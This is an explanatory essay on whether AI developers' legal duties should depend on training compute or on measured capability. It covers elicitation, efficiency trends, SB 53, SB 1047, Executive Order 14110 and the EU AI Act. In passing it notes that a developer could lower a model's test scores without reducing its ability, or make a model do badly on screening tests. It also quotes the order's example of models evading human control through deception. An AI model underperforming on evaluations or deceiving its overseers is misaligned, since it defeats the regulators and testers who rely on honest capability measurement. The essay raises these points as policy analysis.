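# Capability-based duties for AI developers and the need for objective standards of capability

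## What it means to tie a developer's duties to capability

A capability-based duty is a legal duty that an AI developer takes on, or that becomes stricter, when the developer's model reaches a stated level of capability. Capability here means what people can get the model to do with reasonable effort, even if the model does not do it by default. The duty might be to publish a safety plan, to give outside testers access to the model, or to delay a release until better safeguards exist.

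Existing laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute, rather than capability, to decide which models to regulate. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes this approach in the European Union, California and New York. Proposals in the US Congress would put more weight on testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious ones in early December 2026, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. An official who blocks a model because of what it can do will have to defend that finding against a company with strong reasons to contest it.

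### Two invented models

Suppose Company A trains Model A with 2×10^26 FLOP, and Company B trains Model B with 6×10^25 FLOP, 30% as much. Model B does as well as Model A on most tests. What duties should each company have?

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, training Model A would take 50,000 of these chips 21 weeks, and training Model B would take them a little over six. Real training would take longer because chips fall short of their rated speed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI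 models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years, so training Model A would take that laptop six million years.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text. Post-training then shapes the model, largely through reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful assistant (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Nobody has settled how much of the computing power used in training to count. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually added only about 1% to the total. That reason has weakened as developers have put much more computing power into post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises a harder question: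 if a developer uses a large model to write practice material for a small one, does the large model's training count towards the small one's total? The figures for Models A and B are assumed to cover both stages and leave out any such helper models.

GPT-5 did better than its predecessor GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, even though Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute. According to Epoch AI, this happened because new post-training methods let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new post-training matches what used to take $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test.

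Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. His statement appears in a Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A commenter on the forum LessWrong noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes post-training. So models like Model B are already on the market.

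A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California's and New York's are 10^26. Model A exceeds all three, while Model B exceeds only the EU's, so Company B is exempt in California from rules that bind Company A, even though their models perform about equally well.

### Coverage, content and the start of stricter duties

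Whether that result is a fault depends on the line's purpose. People arguing about AI law often conflate three questions: which developers the law covers, what it requires of them, and when a stricter duty begins. A legislature can use a different kind of fact to answer each one.

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, but ties stricter safeguards to capability. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of its requirements concern disclosure. The larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. The framework must describe the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and the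 precautions that follow, but each company sets those thresholds for itself.

Capability can also determine which developers a law covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. A law with that definition would cover both Company A and Company B. It would stop covering them once the leaders were more than a year ahead, even though neither company's model had changed. A model that was dangerous last year probably doesn't become less dangerous because a better one exists, which suggests that a moving definition is better for deciding who is covered than for deciding what safeguards a model needs.

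A duty's trigger is the fact that makes it apply, and capability is one of several possible triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote to advise Governor Gavin Newsom, sorts triggers into four kinds: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; of the cost of development, such as training compute; of the model, such as its score on a test of finding software flaws; and of the model's impact, such as its number of users. These facts become known at different times. A company can estimate training compute before it starts training, but it can test a model only once the model exists and count users only after release. This limits which duties can go with which trigger. For example, a rule about how a developer selects training data cannot sensibly depend on test results from the finished model.

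### Finding out what a model can do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare models. It is like an exam in which every candidate gets the same questions and the same marking scheme. When Model B "does as well on most tests", those tests are benchmarks.

A capability evaluation is the whole process of working out what a model can do. It may include benchmarks, attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the model, or trials in which people try to complete a task using the model. It ends in a judgement about what the results mean, so two teams can agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether the model could guide an unskilled person through a cyberattack.

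Much of the difficulty in measuring capability comes from elicitation, the effort that goes into getting a model's best performance. Testers can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, allow it more computing time per question, or train it further. They can also give it more attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, so the reported success rate depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. The ten-attempt figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying until something works.

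Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If the gain were 5-fold and only Company B made such improvements, Model B would perform like a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP, ahead of Model A. If Company A later did the same work, Model A would pull ahead again without a new pretraining run. *Beyond Training* (2026) credits Pistillo and Villalobos with identifying four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a compute threshold, one of which is to use more computing power when the model answers. It also finds that no existing threshold regime attaches a duty to that use of compute.

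A statement about capability is incomplete unless it specifies how hard someone tried. The definition of capability includes the words "with reasonable effort" for that reason, but it does not specify how much effort is reasonable or who decides.

### What stands in for what

Legislators care about training compute and capability because they care about harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In some industries, regulators can state the risk they will tolerate as a number. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung judge in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. Regulators and companies instead use proxies that are easier to measure, with capability as a proxy for risk and compute as a proxy for capability.

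The link from compute to capability rests on scaling laws, the observed regularity that models with more training compute make fewer errors in predicting text. Models that make fewer of these errors tend to be more capable. But Heim and Koessler themselves point out that scaling laws concern pretraining. A regulator can't learn from prediction error what a model gained from reinforcement learning afterwards, which makes a case like Model B possible.

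Capability is linked to risk because many abilities can serve both good and bad ends. A model that helps chemists design medicines may help someone else design poisons. Koessler and colleagues also list factors other than capability that affect risk, including how many people want to misuse a model, how able they are, and how well prepared society is. If Company A lets only a few vetted laboratories use Model A while Company B offers Model B to anyone, the two models may pose different risks even if they are equally capable.

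Koessler and colleagues assign each kind of threshold a different role. The example of a capability threshold below comes from *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common kind in developers' own safety policies.

| Kind of threshold | Example | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 FLOP in training | First filter, to find models that deserve a closer look |
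| Capability | The model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen | Main trigger for extra safety measures, up to a pause |
| Risk | In US aviation, a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | The ideal test in theory; for now, a guide for setting capability thresholds |

In practice, a test score stands in for capability, because nobody can observe capability directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a system with unusual training data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks. If two models match on most tests, a regulator worried about pathogens still needs to know whether they differ on biology.

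### Two meanings of "objective"

People who call for an objective standard of capability may be asking for either of two things. One is an objective measure, meaning one that gives the same result no matter who applies it. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and two competent laboratories testing the same toy should agree on whether it exceeds that limit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes between whether people agree on how to measure something and whether outsiders can measure it at all. People largely agree on how to measure training compute, despite disputes about what to count, but companies usually keep the figure secret, and an outsider may need to monitor the developer's computers to check it. By contrast, an outsider with access to Model B can rerun its capability tests, but testers have not agreed on which tests to run or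 how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities.

An objective legal standard judges a party by what a reasonable party in its position would have known or done, while a subjective standard judges it by what it actually believed. SB 53 uses both in a single exception. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Good faith is the subjective test, because it depends on what the developer honestly believed, and reasonableness is the objective one. A statement must meet both to be exempt.

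A legal standard can be objective even when the measurement of capability is not, and vice versa. Imagine that Company B tests Model B for an afternoon, without tools, and sincerely concludes that the model cannot break into a protected network. Company B owes nothing more if the law's stricter duties begin when a developer *believes* its model can do so. If they begin when a reasonable developer *would have concluded* that it can, Company B may already be in breach, and a court could reach that result even though no two laboratories would give Model B the same score. Conversely, a legislature could prescribe a test so exact that every tester gets the same score, but attach duties only to developers who know their model's score, which would give Company B a reason never to run the test.

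Suppose the law requires stronger safeguards whenever a reasonable developer would conclude that its model can break into a protected network. Company A and Company B then have the same duties if their models have the same capabilities, regardless of the gap between 2×10^26 and 6×10^25 FLOP. The dispute is now over whether an afternoon of testing without tools was a reasonable attempt to find out what a model can do.

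## Whether capability should be the trigger

A capability trigger would treat Company A and Company B alike, but their duties would then depend on how capable their models are, which is expensive to establish and easy to dispute. Legislators could instead base the duties on training compute, estimated risk, the developer's size or spending, the model's novelty, or its number of users.

| Trigger | Link to harm | When the developer can know it | How hard it is to check |
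|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Indirect, through capability | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly easy, with access to the developer's records |
| Capability | Closer, though access and defences also matter | During or after training | Hard, and dependent on elicitation |
| Estimated risk | Closest | After capability testing, with wide uncertainty | Hardest |
| Size or spending | Indirect, through what a large budget can build | Before training | Easy, from company accounts |
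| Novelty | Indirect, since unfamiliar models may hold surprises | Partly before training | Hard without a rule for what counts as new |
| Number of users | Strong for harms that grow with use, weak for rare catastrophes | After release | Easy for the developer |

Neither estimated risk nor the number of users works well as the only trigger. A law based on risk could leave out a model that is highly capable but demonstrably low-risk, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI. But estimating risk is even harder than measuring capability. User numbers suit harms that grow with an audience, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. But if a model can design a pathogen, a single malicious user is enough to cause harm. Nobody can count users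 until a model is released, when it may be too late to catch the danger, as Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes stale

The main case for capability over compute is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Suppose training becomes g times more efficient each year, so that reaching the same capability takes g times less compute. A developer who wants to match a 10^26 FLOP model after t years then needs

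10^26 / g^t FLOP.

With g = 3, that is 3.3×10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1×10^25 after two. It falls to 10^25, a tenth of the original figure, after ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years. The gap between Model A and Model B, a factor of 3.3, equals about thirteen months of progress at this rate.

The value of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analyzed 231 models and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every h months means g = 2^(12/h), so eight months gives g ≈ 2.8, and the interval runs from 1.8 to 5.3. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of a similar halving time, nine months, for image recognition. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives two more figures in the same range, a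 guess of about 4× a year from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of about 3× from the falling price of using open models.

Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits the equation C = k log F + b, where C is a model's capability score and F its training compute. The slope k comes from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in compute. With k fixed, a rise in b means newer models score higher for the same compute. If b rises by Δ in a year, developers can reach the old score with e^(Δ/k) times less compute, so g = e^(Δ/k). Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review of such estimates, lists this method's result as 6× a year, with an uncertainty range of 2× to 50×.

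*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, gives the highest figure. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute at the time. The weighted average of the slopes is 60× a year, and the median is 16×. This method measures how fast later developers match an existing capability, including by training on a stronger model's output, which is the rate that matters for a legal threshold. The Rosetta Stone analysis leaves out models trained to imitate stronger ones, so it may understate how fast a threshold becomes outdated.

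Epoch AI reviewed this literature and gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training compute, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. The table shows how that range affects a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly gain (g) | Compute to match after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 | 3.3 years |
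| 3 | 3.3×10^25 | 1.1×10^25 | 3.7×10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 1 year |
| 50 | 2×10^24 | 4×10^22 | 8×10^20 | 7 months |

If g were 50, then in three years a single A100 chip could train a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP model in about a month, which suggests that such a rate could not last. The formula also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If gains generally grow with scale, developers with little compute will catch up more slowly than the table implies. Even so, a legislature that picks a number today doesn't know whether it will hold for three years or less than one.

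The largest developers use more compute every year. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model that a developer had officially reported as reaching 10^26 FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the largest training runs have probably passed it. Compute for leading language models grows about 5× a year and AI chip performance per dollar about 1.49×, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. A fixed threshold therefore misses efficient new models and, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, keeps catching older, inefficient ones.

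Regulators could move the threshold, but these two trends call for opposite corrections. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard tests, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Heim and Koessler mention tying the threshold to whichever model has used the most compute instead. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the first rule would give a threshold of 1.1×10^25 after two years at g = 3, and the second would give 2.5×10^27 after two years at 5× a year, a 225-fold difference. The falling threshold tracks a fixed level of capability, so it covers smaller and smaller developers over time. The rising one tracks the leading developers and stops covering capabilities that once seemed worrying enough to regulate.

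Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, made much the same point in 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Ball argued that if regulators keep raising the compute threshold, only the largest firms face any rules, and smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities without facing those rules. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, it eventually covers much of the industry. With a capability trigger, regulators would not have to guess g, but they would still have to choose between a fixed level and a moving frontier.

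### What training compute leaves out

Regular updates would solve the efficiency problem, but developers now also gain capability in ways that the usual count of FLOP captures poorly or misses. In a 2025 post written with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, a model that OpenAI probably built by giving GPT-4o further reinforcement learning. o1, which also takes longer over each answer, scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on competition mathematics, up from 50%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the scores would barely have moved if OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pretraining.

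Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, further weakens the link between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. At that ratio, a developer could come close to Model A with 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. The ratio may not hold for frontier models, but most rules count only the small model's own training. Synthetic data, which is training data written by another model, raises the same difficulty. Producing it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts this compute, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not.

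Tools, extra thinking time, and copies of a model that share the work all add to capability after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train. Caputo (2025) argues more broadly that regulators who monitor pretraining to anticipate new capabilities lose their early warning if developers get those capabilities by other means.

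The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that compute thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism lacked nuance about what such thresholds are for, but they accept that each link from compute to prediction error, to capability and then to risk is imperfect. These imperfections compound. If compute and risk were connected only through these three links, each a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8^3).

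Their defence rests on practical advantages. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, it is easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out computers can check it without seeing how the model works. Compute also rises with development cost, so a high threshold spares small firms. If a developer cuts compute to stay under the threshold and uses the same method, it will get a weaker model, whereas a developer facing a capability test may be able to lower the model's score without reducing its ability. Ball replies that methods change. Every firm already wants to spend less on compute, and a threshold gives it another reason to use less.

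Heim and Koessler also expected that improvements after pretraining would not let a model overtake several generations of larger ones, partly because some of these improvements work better on larger models, so the gains may depend on heavy pretraining. Their expectation looks weaker now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models trained on less than 10^26 FLOP. Compute still separates the few dozen most expensive models from the many thousands of others, but it is much less useful for ranking models near the top.

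### Learning too late and testing too many

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that capability would be a more direct trigger than compute, but argues that people often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. By then, thieves may have copied it or someone may have used it to do serious harm. This objection is strongest for duties that protect the training run, such as security requirements, which are of little use if they take effect after the model has been stolen.

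The objection is weaker for duties that apply at release. A regulator can require tests after training and before launch, and LawAI notes that a capability trigger still works at that stage. Developers can also test partly trained versions, or train small versions first and predict what the full model will do, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend. Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable, pointing out how much forecasters disagree.

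Another option is to base the trigger on the capabilities of a company's last model. If Model A can break into a protected network, its successor probably can too, and a law could require Company A to protect that successor from the first day of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a trigger might be reasonable if legislators draft it cautiously. But it would not cover a new company with no earlier model, or the first model to acquire a dangerous ability, and early warning matters most in those cases.

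Cost is a separate objection. Transformer argues that without a compute threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests for dangerous capabilities on every new model, which would ruin many startups and waste effort on thousands of models that clearly pose no such risk. A legislature could exempt models that are obviously too weak, but it would need a cheap way to identify them, and compute is the usual candidate.

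Someone has to test a model before anyone can act on its capabilities, so the law has to specify who must test. If that duty also depended on capability, a developer could avoid it by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a capability trigger would give developers a perverse incentive not to investigate their own models, and the public still relies on those companies for most of what it knows about the risks. An objective legal standard reduces this incentive by judging developers by what a reasonable developer would have found, but a court still has to decide whether a reasonable developer would have tested the model at all. In practice, the law therefore also needs a trigger that is easier to assess than capability to determine which models must be tested.

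A fixed capability threshold will also cover more small developers over time. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $70 million in 2024. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year and chips give 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, training an equally capable model two years later would cost $70 million / (3 × 1.49)^2, or about $3.5 million, which many startups and some universities could afford.

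Whether the burden on small developers counts against a capability trigger depends on what the threshold is meant to catch. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is no safer because a startup built it, and a startup may have weaker security than a large firm. The burden is more a reason to make testing cheaper, or to have the government pay for it, than to exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler point out that the same capability may become less dangerous as society's defences improve, in which case a regulator could raise the threshold for developers of every size.

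### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid most of these problems by regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though the figure is only an illustration. Michigan's House Bill 4668, as Reason Foundation describes it, would set much lower thresholds of $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any single model.

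Ball and Ramakrishnan base their argument partly on how fast the thing being regulated changes. US law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and stays the same after it ships. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They think AI developers are more like banks. A company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or combine it with another model, so a law aimed at models has to specify when a changed model counts as a new one. A law aimed at the company can instead require regular reports on whatever capabilities the company has found in any of its systems.

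Such a law can also cover dangers that aren't properties of any model, like a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems. And it avoids Ball's earlier complaint about compute, because firms generally want to grow even though they want to cut costs.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, evasion would be easy to spot. A harder problem is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. They admit they have no very good answer beyond spending heavily on society's defences.

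If Company B spends $2 billion a year on research, a spending trigger covers it despite Model B's modest 6×10^25 FLOP. If Company B is a small firm that made Model B cheaply by training it on a larger model's output, the trigger misses it. In either case, a regulator can't tell from the company's spending whether its model needs stronger safeguards. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that the problems of detecting and measuring capabilities remain. Under their proposal, those problems affect what a covered company must do instead of which companies are covered.

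### Covering only models that go beyond the known

Novelty is an attractive trigger because the worst surprises should come from models unlike any that people have examined. US law treats chemicals this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have manufactured in the country, and anything missing from the list counts as new and needs approval. LawAI calls this kind of rule an epistemic element because it depends on what regulators know.

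In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described a capability trigger for AI based on the most capable general models that testing has shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Models that developers expect to perform worse than these should also be safe, so the law would cover only models expected to be more capable. If testers cleared Model A, they would not need to examine a later model from another company that was expected to be weaker, however much compute was used to train it. The law would cover fewer models as regulators learned more.

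The weak point is the word "worse". One model may use more compute and data while another has a better training method, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that a model may be risky simply because it is different. For example, Model B might match Model A on most tests, but Company B may have trained it differently, perhaps in a way that taught it more biology. A regulator would need sensitive details of that training to decide whether the difference matters.

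The proposal also suited 2023 better than it suits a world with dangerous models. Its 24 contributors, including Hooker, wrote that no general model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities. As long as each new leading model passes testing, the safe level rises with the frontier. Once one fails, the level stops rising, and the law applies to every developer that later exceeds it. The rule then works much like an ordinary capability threshold, with all the same testing costs.

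### A compute filter followed by capability tests

The usual compromise is to use compute to decide which models to examine and capability to decide which duties apply to them. Heim and Koessler justify this on the principle that a crude measure should trigger only light or reversible duties, while burdensome, lasting ones should wait for a better measure. Under their scheme, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold must notify the regulator, test the model and take some precautions, which it can drop if the tests show they are unnecessary. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats the threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny. US environmental regulators do something similar when they check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before ordering a full study.

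Transformer adds a rule for moving the filter. Regulators would set it just above the current generation of models and test each model that crosses it. If they find nothing dangerous in that generation, they would raise the filter again. Only a handful of rich companies would have to run the tests at any one time.

This design answers several objections to using each trigger alone. The duty to test no longer depends on the result of the test, small developers aren't covered, and nobody has to restrict a large but harmless model. Capability tests can free a model from further duties if the filter included it by mistake, but they can't correct the opposite mistake, because nobody tests the models that the filter excludes.

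In California, a filter at 10^26 FLOP would require testing for Model A but not Model B. If testers find that Model A can break into protected networks, Company A must add safeguards, while Company B can sell much the same ability without them. Attackers would presumably switch to Model B.

A filter at 10^25 FLOP, like the EU's, covers both models today. But if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a developer will need only 6.7×10^24 FLOP to match Model B in two years, and the new model will fall below the EU's threshold too. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, the developer will need only 6×10^23 FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds will have to keep falling as this trend continues, and that if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

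Since the second stage can correct only one kind of error, the filter should probably sit lower than it would if it alone decided which companies had duties. That means testing more companies, so the extra safety depends on having tests that are cheap enough to run widely. Adding a spending trigger would catch Company B if it is large. To catch a small Company B, the law could also cover any model that performs about as well as those above the threshold. Transformer suggests this and calls it "a bit of a fudge". Someone would have to compare Model B with Model A before deciding whether to test Model B fully, so the first stage would involve a capability judgement, which it was meant to avoid. A short set of general tests might be good enough for this comparison, since the result would decide only whether Company B needs the full evaluation. But Company B would then have a reason to make Model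 B do badly on the short tests.

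## How laws and bills have written capability into their rules

In May 2024 the California Senate passed a bill with a clause very like this "fudge", covering any model that could be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. The Assembly removed the clause within months. LawAI describes two ways to write capability into a law. Drafters can give specific criteria for measuring it, such as a named test with a pass mark, or describe it in general terms and leave someone else to decide whether a model has it. Nearly all drafters so far have chosen a general description, but these descriptions differ in how much they leave undecided and who has to decide it.

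### Executive Order 14110: a description and a stand-in

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a term the order defined twice. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later laws use its figure of 10^26 FLOP.

The first definition mostly describes what a model can do. The model must have learned from broad data, work in many contexts and contain at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It must also show "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples:

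- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, against a wide range of targets
- evading human control through deception.

An official applying this definition to Model A would have to decide how much easier is "substantially" easier, who counts as a non-expert, and how much work a modification can take before it stops being easy. The definition explicitly includes models with safeguards, so a model that could design a pathogen but refuses to do so still counts. But it also sets a minimum number of parameters, so a small model trained to imitate a large one could fall outside it, however dangerous it was.

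The second definition was to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A company could apply these thresholds without judging the model's abilities. LawAI points out that nobody could determine "high levels of performance" with the same certainty. It puts the training compute of the most capable models of 2024 at 5×10^25 FLOP or less, so the general threshold was meant for the next generation of models.

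The biological figure is a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because a small model trained mostly on genetic or protein data could be as worrying as a large general one. This figure is the closest the order came to putting a number on a particular danger, though it depends on the kind of training data and not on any test of the model. Under the stand-in, Company A would have had to report Model A, but Company B would have had no duty to report Model B. The first definition would probably have treated the two models alike.

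### SB 1047 and the performance clause

State senator Scott Wiener's 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of "covered models" to take precautions before training and before release. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, a model would be covered if its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it, or if it could reasonably be expected to have "similar performance capabilities as assessed by commonly used benchmarks".

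The version the Senate passed in May was more precise. It covered a model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to have "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". The comparison would use benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of leading models. According to LawAI, the clause was meant to "future-proof" the bill against gains in training efficiency.

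Suppose Company B trained Model B with 6×10^25 FLOP in 2026. If training became g times more efficient each year, that would be equivalent to 6×10^25 × g² FLOP in 2024. This exceeds 10^26 if g is above about 1.3, and even the low estimates of g are higher. The clause would therefore have covered Model B as well as Model A. Company B could have worked this out before training because the clause relied on expected performance, whereas this is rarely possible with a capability trigger.

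The words "in 2024" made the clause's standard a fixed level of performance, which smaller and smaller training runs would have reached. Deleting them would have made the standard whatever performance 10^26 FLOP could achieve at the time. Model B would still have qualified, because it keeps up with Model A, but a model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP by ordinary methods would not have. According to a footnote in the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, Wiener had agreed to delete the two words, which had stayed in the draft by mistake, but they were still there in May.

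The clause would also have required companies to estimate the benchmark scores of a 10^26 FLOP model at a time when perhaps nobody had trained one. "Could reasonably be expected" is an objective legal standard, but the bill did not name the benchmarks, so two reasonable developers could have chosen different tests and reached different answers. Those tests would have measured general performance, so a matching score would have shown that a model was advanced, but not whether it could help anyone make a weapon.

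The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, and a coalition of industry associations opposed the bill. LawAI attributes the later amendments to critics who argued that the bill as a whole would stifle innovation. Small developers had particular reason to worry about the performance clause, because it would have covered companies their size as training got cheaper.

#### From "or" to "and"

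The Assembly replaced the clause with a minimum cost. In outline, and leaving aside a separate rule for fine-tuned models, the two versions were:

- **May 2024:** compute above 10^26 FLOP, *or* performance similar to that of such a model in 2024
- **Final version:** compute above 10^26 FLOP, *and* a training cost above $100 million.

The performance clause had extended coverage to some models below the compute threshold, and the cost floor then narrowed it. The May version would have covered Model B, but the final version did not.

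Model A might have fallen outside the bill too. LawAI judged that the $100 million floor changed nothing in the short term, because a run above 10^26 FLOP then cost more than that. Heim and Koessler estimated about $70 million, and at that price the floor would have exempted some runs above 10^26 FLOP immediately. If computing per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, training Model A in 2026 would cost 2 × $70 million / 1.49², or about $63 million. Starting from $100 million gives about $90 million, also below the floor. The bill told developers to use average market prices for cloud computing, so the true figure could differ, but the floor would have exempted larger and larger models as computing got cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the floor.

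#### Capability as a duty

Capability also affected which duties SB 1047 imposed on developers of covered models. The March draft defined a "hazardous capability" as one that people could use to cause certain harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition included abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model, so a developer could not have relied on a test of the model as it came out of training. Drafts from that spring let developers avoid many of the duties by certifying that a model had no such capability.

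The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), dropped "hazardous capability" and defined "critical harm" instead. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". It also had to keep enough detail about its tests for third parties to replicate them. That moves towards an objective measure, because outsiders could check the results by rerunning the tests. But rerunning them would not have shown whether the developer had chosen the right tests, or what result would make a model "reasonably capable".

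Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, writing that smaller models could be "equally or even more dangerous", as quoted in the Kiowa County Press. The deleted performance clause would have partly met that objection, since it covered models that matched larger ones with less compute. It would still have missed a small specialised model that was dangerous in one field but mediocre overall.

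### The European Union's presumption

Under the European Union's *AI Act*, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider (the company that puts it on the market). Article 51, which contains this rule, requires capabilities to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but does not name any.

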